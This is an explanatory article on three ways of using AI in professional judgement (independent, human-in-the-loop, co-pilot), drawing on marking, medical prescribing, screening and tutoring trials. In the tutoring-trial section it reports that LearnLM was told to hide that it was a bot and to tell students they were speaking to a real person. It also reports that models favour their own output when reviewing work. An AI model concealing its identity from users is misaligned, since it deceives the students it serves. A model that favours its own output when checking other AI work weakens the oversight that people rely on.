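# Independent, human-in-the-loop and co-pilot uses of AI in professional judgement

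## What the three models are and how they differ

Professional judgement is the use of expert training on a particular case, as when a teacher grades an essay or a doctor interprets a scan. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now make such judgements, and schools, hospitals and law firms can use them in three ways. In the independent model, the AI's judgement takes effect without a professional reviewing that case first. In the human-in-the-loop model, the AI makes the judgement, and a professional (the reviewer) must approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. In the co-pilot model, the professional does the work and decides, while the AI makes suggestions, drafts parts or offers criticism along the way.

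The three models differ in who forms the first judgement on a case, whose act makes a judgement take effect, and when a human can step in. Their definitions don't depend on the quality of the AI, so a school could run the same software under any of the three.

| Model | Who judges first | Whose act makes it take effect | When a human can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The AI | The AI's | Afterwards, if at all |
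| Human-in-the-loop | The AI | The professional's | After the AI has judged, before anything takes effect |
| Co-pilot | The professional | The professional's | At every point |

The human-in-the-loop and co-pilot models both end with a professional's decision. In the human-in-the-loop model, the professional starts from the AI's finished answer, while in the co-pilot model they start from the case itself. Two people who agree that "a human should stay in charge" can therefore want different models.

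### One essay under each model

Suppose a sixteen-year-old hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War. The teacher marks out of 20, with five points each for argument, evidence, structure and language. The student relies heavily on a letter the class read the week before but forgets to say where it comes from, and the AI has no record of that lesson.

Under the independent model, the student uploads the essay and the AI compares it with the marking scheme. It finds no source for the letter, gives two out of five for evidence and 12 overall, writes a page of comments, and sends everything to the student and the gradebook. The teacher doesn't open the essay or sign off on the mark, but may see a class summary, if the school has set one up, with the spread of marks and perhaps a list of odd results. The school approved the system at the start of the year and the teacher wrote the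 marking scheme, but those decisions covered all the essays at once. If the student protests that the letter came from class, the teacher can raise the mark, but by then the student has already read that the evidence was poor.

Under the human-in-the-loop model, the AI does the same work and arrives at the same 12, but the software holds the result as a draft. The teacher opens the essay alongside the proposed mark and comments, recognises the letter, raises the score for evidence from two to four, deletes the complaint about the missing source and approves 14. The student sees only the approved version. The teacher's signature covers this mark on this essay, including the scores for the three criteria the teacher left unchanged.

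Under the co-pilot model, the teacher reads the essay first, recognises the letter and settles on 14. The AI might point out that the third paragraph repeats the second, or that the teacher gave a similar essay one point more for structure an hour ago. It might also turn the teacher's scribbled notes into a readable paragraph of feedback. The teacher uses some of this and ignores the rest. The mark is the teacher's own judgement, because the AI never proposes one for the teacher to approve.

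In the independent model, a person can still supervise the running system through samples, alerts or statistics without approving each case. This is usually called human-on-the-loop. The teacher with the class summary is on the loop, but the use is still independent because the 12 reached the student before any professional had looked at the essay.

Schools can also combine the models. In selective referral, the AI decides some cases alone and refers the rest to a professional under a fixed rule. For example, it might grade essays independently but refer any within a point of the pass mark to a teacher.

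### Where the distinctions come from

The idea of dividing a task between person and machine by degrees is much older than current AI and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles that a person on the surface steers remotely. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone, so they proposed automating part of the job. They drew up a scale of ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic, with the machine taking a larger part in the decision at each level.

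They also described supervisory control, in which a person instructs a machine that can act by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, watches it, and intervenes occasionally. In an experimental system at the same laboratory, an operator could store a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run them, and take back control by pulling on the control stick. Human-on-the-loop supervision descends from this arrangement.

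A single scale can't show how the level of automation varies between parts of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. For the essay, these would be reading in the text, comparing it with the marking scheme, settling the mark and releasing it to the student. The independent model automates all four. The human-in-the-loop model automates the first two and has the AI propose the mark, but leaves its release to the teacher. The co-pilot model may automate much of the analysis, while a human decides the mark and releases it. The paper also warns that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination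 tasks. For teachers, checking an AI's comments against an essay is one of these new tasks.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) later challenged the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. This is easiest to see in the co-pilot model, where a tool that checks every sentence of the essay against every criterion is highly automated, but the teacher can still overrule or ignore all of its output.

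In education the best-known scheme comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. There Vuorikari, Punie and Cabrera Giraldez (2020), in *Emerging technologies and the teaching profession*, sorted educational software by how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how likely. Where both are high, a human has to be part of the decision, according to the Spanish summary of the report, INTEF's *Las tecnologías emergentes y la docencia* (2021). This gives three roles, which Inria's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a training sheet for teachers, illustrates as follows:

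- **Teacher in the loop:** software that marks high-stakes exams or diagnoses a learning disability. A mistake could cost the student an opportunity, so the software first recommends a decision, with enough information for an educator to review it, and the educator decides whether to carry it out.
- **Teacher over the loop:** an adaptive learning platform that picks a student's next exercise. The teacher keeps an overview, and can intervene if the system's behaviour needs changing.
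- **Teacher out of the loop:** an educational app that a child uses outside school, where harm is both unlikely and slight. No teacher needs to watch.

Teacher in the loop matches the human-in-the-loop model. The other two roles are forms of the independent model, one with someone on the loop and one without. The scheme covers only software that relies on autonomous decision-making, so it does not include the co-pilot.

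The scheme also differs in purpose from the table above, since it recommends an arrangement for a given level of risk, whereas the table identifies the arrangement that a school actually has. Under the scheme, the First World War essay might need only a teacher over the loop if it were practice homework, but it would need one in the loop if it were part of a final grade. The report does not keep strictly to the measure of harm, either. In one of its classroom scenarios, a virtual assistant proposes how to divide a class into groups, and the teacher moves two students before the class comes in. INTEF labels this scenario teacher in the loop, which fits what the teacher does, even though a poor grouping for one lesson would not be a severe harm.

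### The same words with other meanings

None of these terms has a settled meaning, and "co-pilot" is probably the least reliable. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose AI agents take a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written report. In its autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In its "co-pilot mode", the agents stop at the end of each stage, and the person either lets them continue or sends the work back with notes, for instance because the literature review missed a paper. The agents produce the work and a human approves it, so by the three questions this "co-pilot mode" is the human-in-the-loop model.

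The label "human-in-the-loop" is hardly more reliable. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems with that label are really the opposite, because the human is in control and the AI only helps. A video service that decides what to show and takes corrections from people is human-in-the-loop in their sense. Their contrasting example is a doctor who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's painful knee. An AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes, and the doctor either explains that relieving acute pain matters more or changes the prescription. They call this AI-in-the-loop, and it corresponds to the co-pilot model. One sign of such a system, they add, is that the work would go on without the AI. The teacher in the co-pilot example could finish the marking without the software, only more slowly.

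Natarajan and colleagues define human-in-the-loop more loosely than the table does, since they require human input somewhere in the system, not approval of every case. They include automated grading in which an instructor sets the grading policy and reviews the uncertain cases. An assignment that the AI grades with confidence may therefore be returned to the student without the instructor reading it. This is selective referral, and the confident grades fall under the independent model.

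A third vocabulary comes from the Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis in Germany, whose *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "human control", the AI assists and cannot start anything until a user confirms it. This level covers both the co-pilot model and strict case-by-case approval. At the next level, "human-in-the-loop", people take part in most decisions and can correct automatic ones later. "Human-on-the-loop" covers systems such as automated lending, as long as someone can overturn a decision afterwards. If nobody can, the system is "human-out-of-the-loop".

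A marking product described as human-in-the-loop may require teachers to approve every mark, or only the doubtful ones, or it may just let them correct marks after students have seen them. A school buying one would do better to ask the supplier what has to happen before a student sees a mark.

### How one model turns into another

Even a clear answer from the supplier describes only how people are supposed to use the product. Suppose the school has chosen the human-in-the-loop model. In September the teacher reads every essay before approving the mark, and the AI's marks mostly look right. By December there are 120 essays in the queue, and the teacher has begun to skim the AI's comments and click "approve". The software is the same as in September, and the gradebook still records a teacher's approval beside each mark. But the First World War essay now goes out with a mark of 12, the letter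 from class still counts against the student, and no professional has reviewed the case. In practice the school is now using the independent model, which matters wherever the law requires real oversight.

Poretschkin and colleagues describe this mechanism in general terms, noting that users who overestimate a system may stop supervising it properly, so that it operates with more autonomy than anyone intended. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standards, addresses the same danger. It requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation, on the ground that people cannot stay aware of a system passively. It adds that less active involvement may slow users' response in an emergency and lead them to lose knowledge and skills over the long term. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability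 through long use of AI.

Review can fail because a teacher doesn't read the essay, or because the teacher reads it and still accepts a bad mark. The second failure can be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a teacher might remember the lesson about the letter but let the two out of five for evidence stand because the AI gave it. Some writers use the term more broadly, as CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* does for relying too heavily on AI systems in general.

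Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice for any reason, even when the person had no way of knowing it was wrong, as with a substitute teacher who never saw the lesson. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a teacher dismisses a correct warning that two essays of equal quality have received different marks. In the human-factors literature, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse", and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, paired it with "disuse", the failure to use an automated aid enough. A school that trains its teachers only to distrust the AI may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

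Users' habits can also move a product between the other two models. A tired teacher with a co-pilot tool may start asking it for a mark before reading the essay, and so end up reviewing the AI's judgement. Another teacher, using the approval screen, may cover the proposed mark until they have read the essay and decided on their own, which turns a human-in-the-loop product into a co-pilot that offers a second opinion.

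## The case for letting AI decide independently

A school that adopts the independent model by accident lacks the protections that people build into a system they intend to run unsupervised, so supporters of the model would rather choose it openly. They recommend it for bounded tasks, where the AI works from a known set of information and picks from a short list of answers, and where someone can later check whether it was right. On such tasks, they say, AI can match or beat professionals and can serve people who have no professional to see. They add that its errors are easier to measure and correct than those of many people.

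### The argument

Some of the best evidence of AI's ability comes from medicine. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the written records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to two experienced doctors. At triage, when the record is thinnest, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients, against 55% and 50% for the doctors. The doctors were specialists in internal medicine and saw only text, so the result doesn't show how well an emergency doctor does at the bedside. However, o1 is now far behind the best models.

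If the AI is the better judge, human review improves the results only when the reviewer catches more errors than they add by overruling correct decisions. In some trials, AI alone scored higher than doctors working with it, and supporters of independence therefore doubt that review always helps.

People who argue for independent AI on grounds of access compare it with late care or no care, instead of with a good doctor. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments in Utah, says that the average wait for a dermatologist there is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that a patient with melanoma is better off if dermatologists aren't busy with basic acne.

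A shortage of doctors supports letting AI decide independently only if human review would use up doctors' time. Distance alone doesn't rule out review, because a doctor in another city can approve a prescription on a screen. Prices give some idea of how much doctors' time matters. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions by AI in Utah, charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor and initially charged $4 for an AI renewal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises the analysis of the law professor Michelle Mello, who thinks the shortage of rural doctors is a reason to consider AI renewal seriously, but notes that patients who skip the visit lose an occasion for preventive care.

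The third argument is that faults are easier to correct in one AI system than in many separate professionals. If a hundred doctors each have a bad habit, someone has to find and correct a hundred habits. An AI system can log every decision, so its operator can find a fault once and remove it everywhere. But until someone finds the fault, it can affect everyone the system serves.

### Safeguards in place of case-by-case review

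The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps that Doctronic's pilot uses in place of the reviewer.

The AI may only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan, and the list excludes controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The software then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory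 tests. The renewal goes to the pharmacy if the answers fit the guidelines, or to a doctor for a decision if they raise a concern.

The patient and the pharmacist can also stop a renewal. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist, who sees that the prescription came from an AI, can refer it to one. These safeguards work only if one of them has a reason to be suspicious, so they don't replace a doctor who reviews the case regardless.

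The last safeguard is staged release, in which doctors check less as evidence builds up. Utah uses it for both companies.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each case before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

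The first stage is the human-in-the-loop model, and the other two are independent, with doctors on the loop. Accounts differ on some details. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives Doctronic's first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports a monthly sample for Nolla, while KDXU describes a weekly one.

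Checking a sample of an AI's work is a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases and doctors check a tenth of its work, they will see that mistake about once in every 10,000 cases the AI handles. Protection against rare dangers therefore has to come mainly from the exclusion rules.

### Utah's two pilots

On October 5, 2026, Nolla began issuing prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the app scores the acne and chooses among eight creams, gels and other skin treatments. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If the app's confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a doctor.

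Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* explains that Nolla can move to a lighter stage only if the AI's prescriptions agree with the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, however many patients Nolla has reached. The AI must also miss no "hard stops", which are facts about a patient that rule out the drug or call for a doctor at once.

Zero misses in 100 patients can't prove much about rare errors. If an error has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. An error rate of almost 3% is therefore compatible with no errors in 100 cases. Only patients who have a hard stop test whether the AI notices it. If ten of the first 100 have one, the AI could catch all ten and still have a long-run miss rate of about a quarter. Fadul says the company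 tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases included enough patients who should not get the drugs.

Doctronic's renewals carry more risk. The drugs on its list include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide for irregular heartbeat. One of the founders, Adam Oskowitz, called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". As evidence, the company cited a study comparing the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched theirs in 81%. Both founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription, and a match rate measures how often the AI agrees with doctors, so it can't by itself show that the AI is safer than they are.

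Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed 720 and sent 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals, or about 655, and asked for more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and accepted all but about 22. Doctors thought that about 87 of the 280 requests the AI held back could have been renewed.

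Doctronic can therefore report 91% or 97% agreement, depending on whether it counts the second opinion. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Under a 95% threshold like Nolla's, Doctronic's pilot would advance only if the second opinion counted.

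Because doctors don't always agree with each other, the right target is for an AI to agree with them as often as they agree with one another, not 100% of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the AI met this target and that the reviewers' disagreements mostly involved mild risks. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are now expected to publish this comparison. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom.

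These figures also don't directly measure independent use, because seven months after the launch Doctronic was still in its first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

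Doctors' representatives objected to the way the state introduced the pilot as well as to the product. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, the state acknowledged a day later (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state continued the pilot but started an outside evaluation, tightened health-record requirements and removed at least one drug from the list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician the board chose oversees its reviews.

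### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Independent AI has a longer record in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and gives a result without an eye specialist.

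The agency relied on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), who tested 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Staff took the photographs after brief training, and an independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. The AI detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance. The AI could give a result for 96% of patients.

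A positive result from the AI sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines them before anyone treats them. Only patients with a negative result rely on the AI alone, and they are told to come back in a year. The AI missed about one in eight patients with the disease, but this is much easier to accept than missing one in eight heart attacks, because the condition usually progresses slowly and the next screening gives another chance to find it.

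Direct evidence also supports the access argument here. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to AI screening at their clinic appointment or to a referral to an eye specialist with encouragement to go. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. At these rates, an AI that misses one case in eight would still find far more disease than referral to a specialist, because most referred patients do not go.

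### Tutors that teach students directly

Most teaching has no such clear standard. An AI tutor judges what a student has misunderstood and what to explain next, and the student gets its reply before a teacher sees it, so each reply fits the independent model. Three randomised trials from 2026 had mixed results.

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes for about eight weeks. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in some of their lessons and gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students and Gemini exchanged more than 113,000 messages, too many for anyone to approve individually. But the teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, and the report calls their part as essential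 as Gemini's. The trial therefore supports a limited form of independence, in which an AI's replies go unchecked within a lesson that a teacher runs.

It also complicates the argument from access, because students who started out stronger gained more, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier skill. At that rate, a student who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. An AI tutor can reach a school that is short of qualified teachers and still do little for the students who most need tutoring.

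The other two trials were less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found that the Khan Academy learning platform with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those from the platform without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

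In *StudentBench* (2026), an AI did nearly the whole job of tutoring. The AI decided what to teach, planned the lessons, tutored students by text, and wrote the practice problems and their answer keys. Students preparing for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, learned as much from it as from human tutors. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students in which access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor freely did better than those who first had to read on their own.

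*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. An AI tutor seems to do well when it prepares students for a known test or when a teacher has fitted it to the course. Giving students access is, by itself, a poor predictor of how much they learn. The case for an independent tutor is strongest where a fixed exam defines success, which is also where a school can most easily check whether the tutor works.

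### Automated scoring of state exams

When AI marks exams, its score becomes the student's official result. A scoring engine learns from essays that people have marked, then gives new essays the scores those people would probably have given. States can test the engine before use by comparing how closely it agrees with human markers to how closely the markers agree with each other.

Texas introduced a form of selective referral for the written answers in its state tests. An automated engine marks the answers and refers any that it scores with low confidence or classifies as unusual to a person. People rescore about a quarter of all responses. The *Texas Tribune* reported in 2024 that the engine was trained on about 3,000 responses, each scored by two people. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

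Massachusetts had a similar system, which went wrong in 2025. Its engine marked the essays in the state tests, and people gave 10% of them a second reading. That summer, a third-grade teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell read her students' essays and saw that some of the scores made no sense. She told her principal, who told the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, then read about 1,000 essays, and described one that had received zero when it deserved six points out of seven. The district alerted the state, NBC10 Boston reported.

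Massachusetts's contractor, Cognia, found roughly 1,400 essays with wrong scores and rescored them. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, notified 145 districts and corrected the data in August. The scores were still preliminary, because the state sends results to districts early each year so they can report problems.

Supporters of automated scoring can point out that once people knew about the fault, the contractor could search every essay for it and correct the scores in a few weeks. They could not trace a careless human marker's mistakes this way.

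How the fault was found is less reassuring. A random 10% sample would have contained about 140 of the 1,400 faulty essays, yet in this account a teacher reading on her own initiative raised the alarm. The second readings may have happened before the fault appeared, or the bad scores may have looked like ordinary disagreements between markers. The errors averaged about ten per district across 145 districts, few enough for most districts to overlook. The appeal stage worked because the teacher had the essays, knew the students and still had time to object. A parent who saw only a score would have had little basis for an appeal.

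### How far the ability extends

All these examples are narrow, and AI does less well when a job combines many tasks and the finished work is judged against a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Despite this very fast rise, a client who accepted all of the AI's work on these projects would still get a worse result than a professional's more than half the time.

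For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

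Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for safeguards because companies may reduce human checking by having one AI check another. Doctronic's plan includes a language model's review of every conversation. Such a review can catch clear rule violations, but a company that relies on it should first test it on errors that people have found.

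### When independence is defensible

The case for letting an AI decide independently depends on whether it has the information it needs, as well as on how well it agrees with professionals. IDx-DR receives the photographs of the retina that it needs. In the First World War example, the marking AI lacked the letter that the class had read, and greater skill at marking would not have supplied it. A school could give the AI a record of each lesson, or restrict it to tasks that don't depend on one.

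Someone also has to be able to discover a wrong decision in time to correct it. A student can query a score on a practice essay the next day, and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. But a patient wrongly cleared by an AI in eye screening may feel well for years, so screening depends on repeat appointments and on careful testing of the AI beforehand. When an error is both hidden and irreversible, neither an appeal nor a later audit will help the person affected.

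The case for independent AI also depends on the alternative. Independent screening is easy to defend in a clinic where most patients would otherwise go unexamined, but harder to defend next door to an eye hospital with free appointments. A teacher who has time to read 30 essays loses a lot by handing them to an AI. But if a student would otherwise get no comments on a weekly practice essay, the AI can make some mistakes and still leave the student better off, provided the mark doesn't count towards a grade and the student can easily ask the teacher about it.

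## The case for human approval of every AI output

A student can ignore a poor comment on a practice essay but may lose a college place because of a wrong mark in a final exam. Supporters of the human-in-the-loop model want a professional to review judgements this important before they take effect. Some of their reasons would still apply even if the AI marked as accurately as a teacher.

### Why each case should have a human

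Part of the case concerns what an institution owes the people it judges. On this view, someone whose future depends on a decision should have their case considered by a person who can explain the result and reconsider it. Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exam regulator, Ofqual, made a practical version of this argument in January 2026, when he told MPs that AI wasn't ready to mark alone because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*).

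No experiment can settle this moral claim. A sceptic may reply that students would rather have an accurate mark than one given by a human, which is a strong objection where the AI is clearly more accurate. The claim is also hard for its supporters to live up to, because a teacher who approves a mark without reading the essay gives the student no attention and misleads them into believing that a teacher read it.

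Professionals also know things the AI doesn't, as when the teacher recognised the letter from class. Lesson records could give the AI that information, but teachers know much that they never write down, such as whether a particular student needs pressing or would give up.

Requiring approval can stop an error before anyone acts on it. In Massachusetts, a teacher noticed the incorrect essay scores only after they had gone out to school districts. But approval also delays good decisions. In Doctronic's pilot in Utah, a second doctor accepted most of the renewals that the first had questioned, so some patients waited unnecessarily. Trials have tested whether reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delay.

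### What approval has to include

The workflow has five steps: the AI drafts a judgement, the software displays it, and the professional reviews it, edits or rejects it, and then releases it. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system for marking university project reports, has a fuller version. Chen, Li and colleagues first interviewed six instructors about how they mark. The instructors skimmed the whole pile, picked a few reports as benchmarks, and often went back to change earlier marks as their sense of the class improved.

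The software follows the same order. The AI suggests criteria, and the instructor selects and refines them. The AI then gives each report provisional scores and comments, which the instructor reads before choosing the benchmarks. Next, the AI reassesses every report against those benchmarks. The instructor corrects and adds comments, and the AI combines everything into feedback for the student. Because the instructor helps shape the standard as well as checking the results, they have a better basis for disagreeing with a score than if they saw only the final number.

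Approval is only meaningful if the reviewer can see the student's work, the marking criteria, and the AI's score and reasons for each criterion. It also helps to know what information the AI had, since a teacher who knows it has no lesson records will look out for things like the missing letter. The reviewer must be able to change any part of the draft or discard it and start again. Changing or rejecting a draft should take little more effort than approving it, because reviewers will approve more drafts if approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification. Nothing should reach the student until the reviewer has acted.

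A pilot in Washington State shows why reviewers need to see the marking criteria. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 teachers tried an AI marking platform with their classes. One teacher had set an assessment out of 10 and found that the AI had marked some students out of 20. Another saw it deduct points for things that weren't in the marking scheme. A reviewer could easily spot both errors with the scheme at hand, but not from a total alone. Of the 13 teachers who answered the survey, 18% (two or three people) called the AI's feedback incorrect or misleading.

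The teachers trusted the AI's written comments more than its scores and treated the comments as a first draft. The platform let them choose whether students could read the comments and resubmit before the teacher reviewed them. With this option, teachers approved the grades but not the feedback. That may be sensible, because one English teacher normally took two to three weeks to mark writing and her students loved the prospect of a quick answer. Holding every comment for approval would have delayed their feedback. But students also came to a teacher confused about why the comments were so positive when the score was low, and reviewing the comments first might have prevented that.

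### Tutors who approved every message

Approval is easier to study when the outputs are short. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi report a randomised trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025.

The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, the 91 students in one group received a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake, and the 74 in the other group entered an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software randomly selected whether the tutor would write the messages or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, would draft them. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.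 Seventeen qualified teachers tutored the students and supervised LearnLM. They had to revise each draft until they would have been satisfied to send it themselves.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The share is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always in an emoji. The tutors altered or rewrote 926 drafts in all. Pace was the most common reason, accounting for 44% of the changes. LearnLM was instructed to guide students with questions, and it often kept asking why an answer was right after the student had understood and wanted to leave. Another 34% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% adjusted its tone. One tutor liked to greet a student she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. This is good evidence for the argument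 from context, because the tutors' changes relied heavily on what they could tell about the student.

The team reports no harmful messages and only five with factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. In another, it told a student that they had answered "certain" when they had answered "impossible". However, the team looked for errors only among the messages that tutors had changed, so it didn't count any mistakes in messages that tutors approved as written. Five is therefore a minimum, and the trial can't be used to calculate a correction rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers put right.

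The learning results, adjusted for how well students did beforehand, were as follows.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on retrying the question | Right on any later question in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with tutor approval | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because students answered the new question without help. LearnLM's lead over tutors working alone was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% range for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The team puts the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these methods in their own chats, the trial would understate the difference.

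LearnLM with a tutor checking every message taught about as well as a tutor alone, and perhaps better. Supporters of approval can cite this result, but it doesn't show that the checking was responsible. No group used LearnLM without a tutor, so nobody knows whether the tutors' 926 changes helped students learn or only made the chats more pleasant.

The trial also bears on students' right to know who they are talking to. LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to let students know it was a bot. Its instructions included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. The students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. The reminder is at least half true if a qualified teacher approves each line, but it would be a lie if no teacher did.

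### National exams in Estonia and England

An exam essay takes minutes to check, compared with seconds for a chat message, and a bad mark can do more damage than a bad message because it can affect a student for years. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help to mark essays in Estonia, which is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers. The study used 1,545 essays from trial exams in 2024, about half by year 9 students and half by year 12 students, each already marked by two human assessors. Models from OpenAI and Google then scored the essays using the official marking scheme, which has nine criteria worth up to three points each.

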